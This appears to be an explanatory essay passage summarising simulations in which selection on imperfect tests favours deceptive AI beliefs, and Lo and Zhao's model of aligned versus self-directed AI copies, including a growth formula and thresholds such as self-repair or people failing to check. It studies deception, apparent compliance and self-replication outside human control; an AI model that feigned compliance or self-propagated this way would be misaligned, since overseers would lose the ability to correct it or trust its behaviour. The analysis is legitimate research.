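The share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when test scores are uncorrelated with true value, about 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. In the simplest simulation, selection with an uninformative test raised the share from 25% to about 35%. In a more complex simulation, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value. Steadily improving the test reduced deception but also lowered scores, which could discourage companies from adopting this approach. Combining both measures with random changes between generations reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points without lowering scores. The simulated models do not reason or learn, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

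Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their model, an aligned copy of a system spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. Making humanity richer or more numerous does not by itself give aligned copies an advantage, because self-directed copies benefit too. Aligned copies gain an advantage if all the copies can fail at once, perhaps because they share weights or equipment, and people then choose which ones to restore.

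Suppose that in a normal period each aligned copy leaves two copies and each self-directed copy leaves three. In one period out of five, a shared failure destroys all of them, and people restore only the aligned ones. A lineage, meaning a system and its descendants, that consists only of self-directed copies will grow fastest until the first failure and then disappear. If a share f of its copies are aligned, the lineage will multiply in the long run by an average per period of

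(3 − f)^0.8 × f^0.2

This is 1.74 if every copy is aligned, but it reaches its maximum of 1.82 if 60% are, so selection would favour the mixture. Selection would favour no alignment at all if people mistakenly restored self-directed copies at more than 43% of the rate for aligned ones, or if self-directed copies could restore themselves at that rate.

Lo and Zhao find thresholds of this kind in their own model and give several reasons why a population might cross them. AI systems may learn to repair themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small share of them. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Stricter control can make alignment worse if the checks are imperfect, since heavy penalties may favour systems that only appear to comply. Even if selection still favours some alignment,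 that amount may be too little for humans to survive.

Heylighen is right that today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and copying. But in Lo and Zhao's model, this dependence favours helpful systems only if people can tell them from systems that merely look helpful, and training on scores may make that harder.
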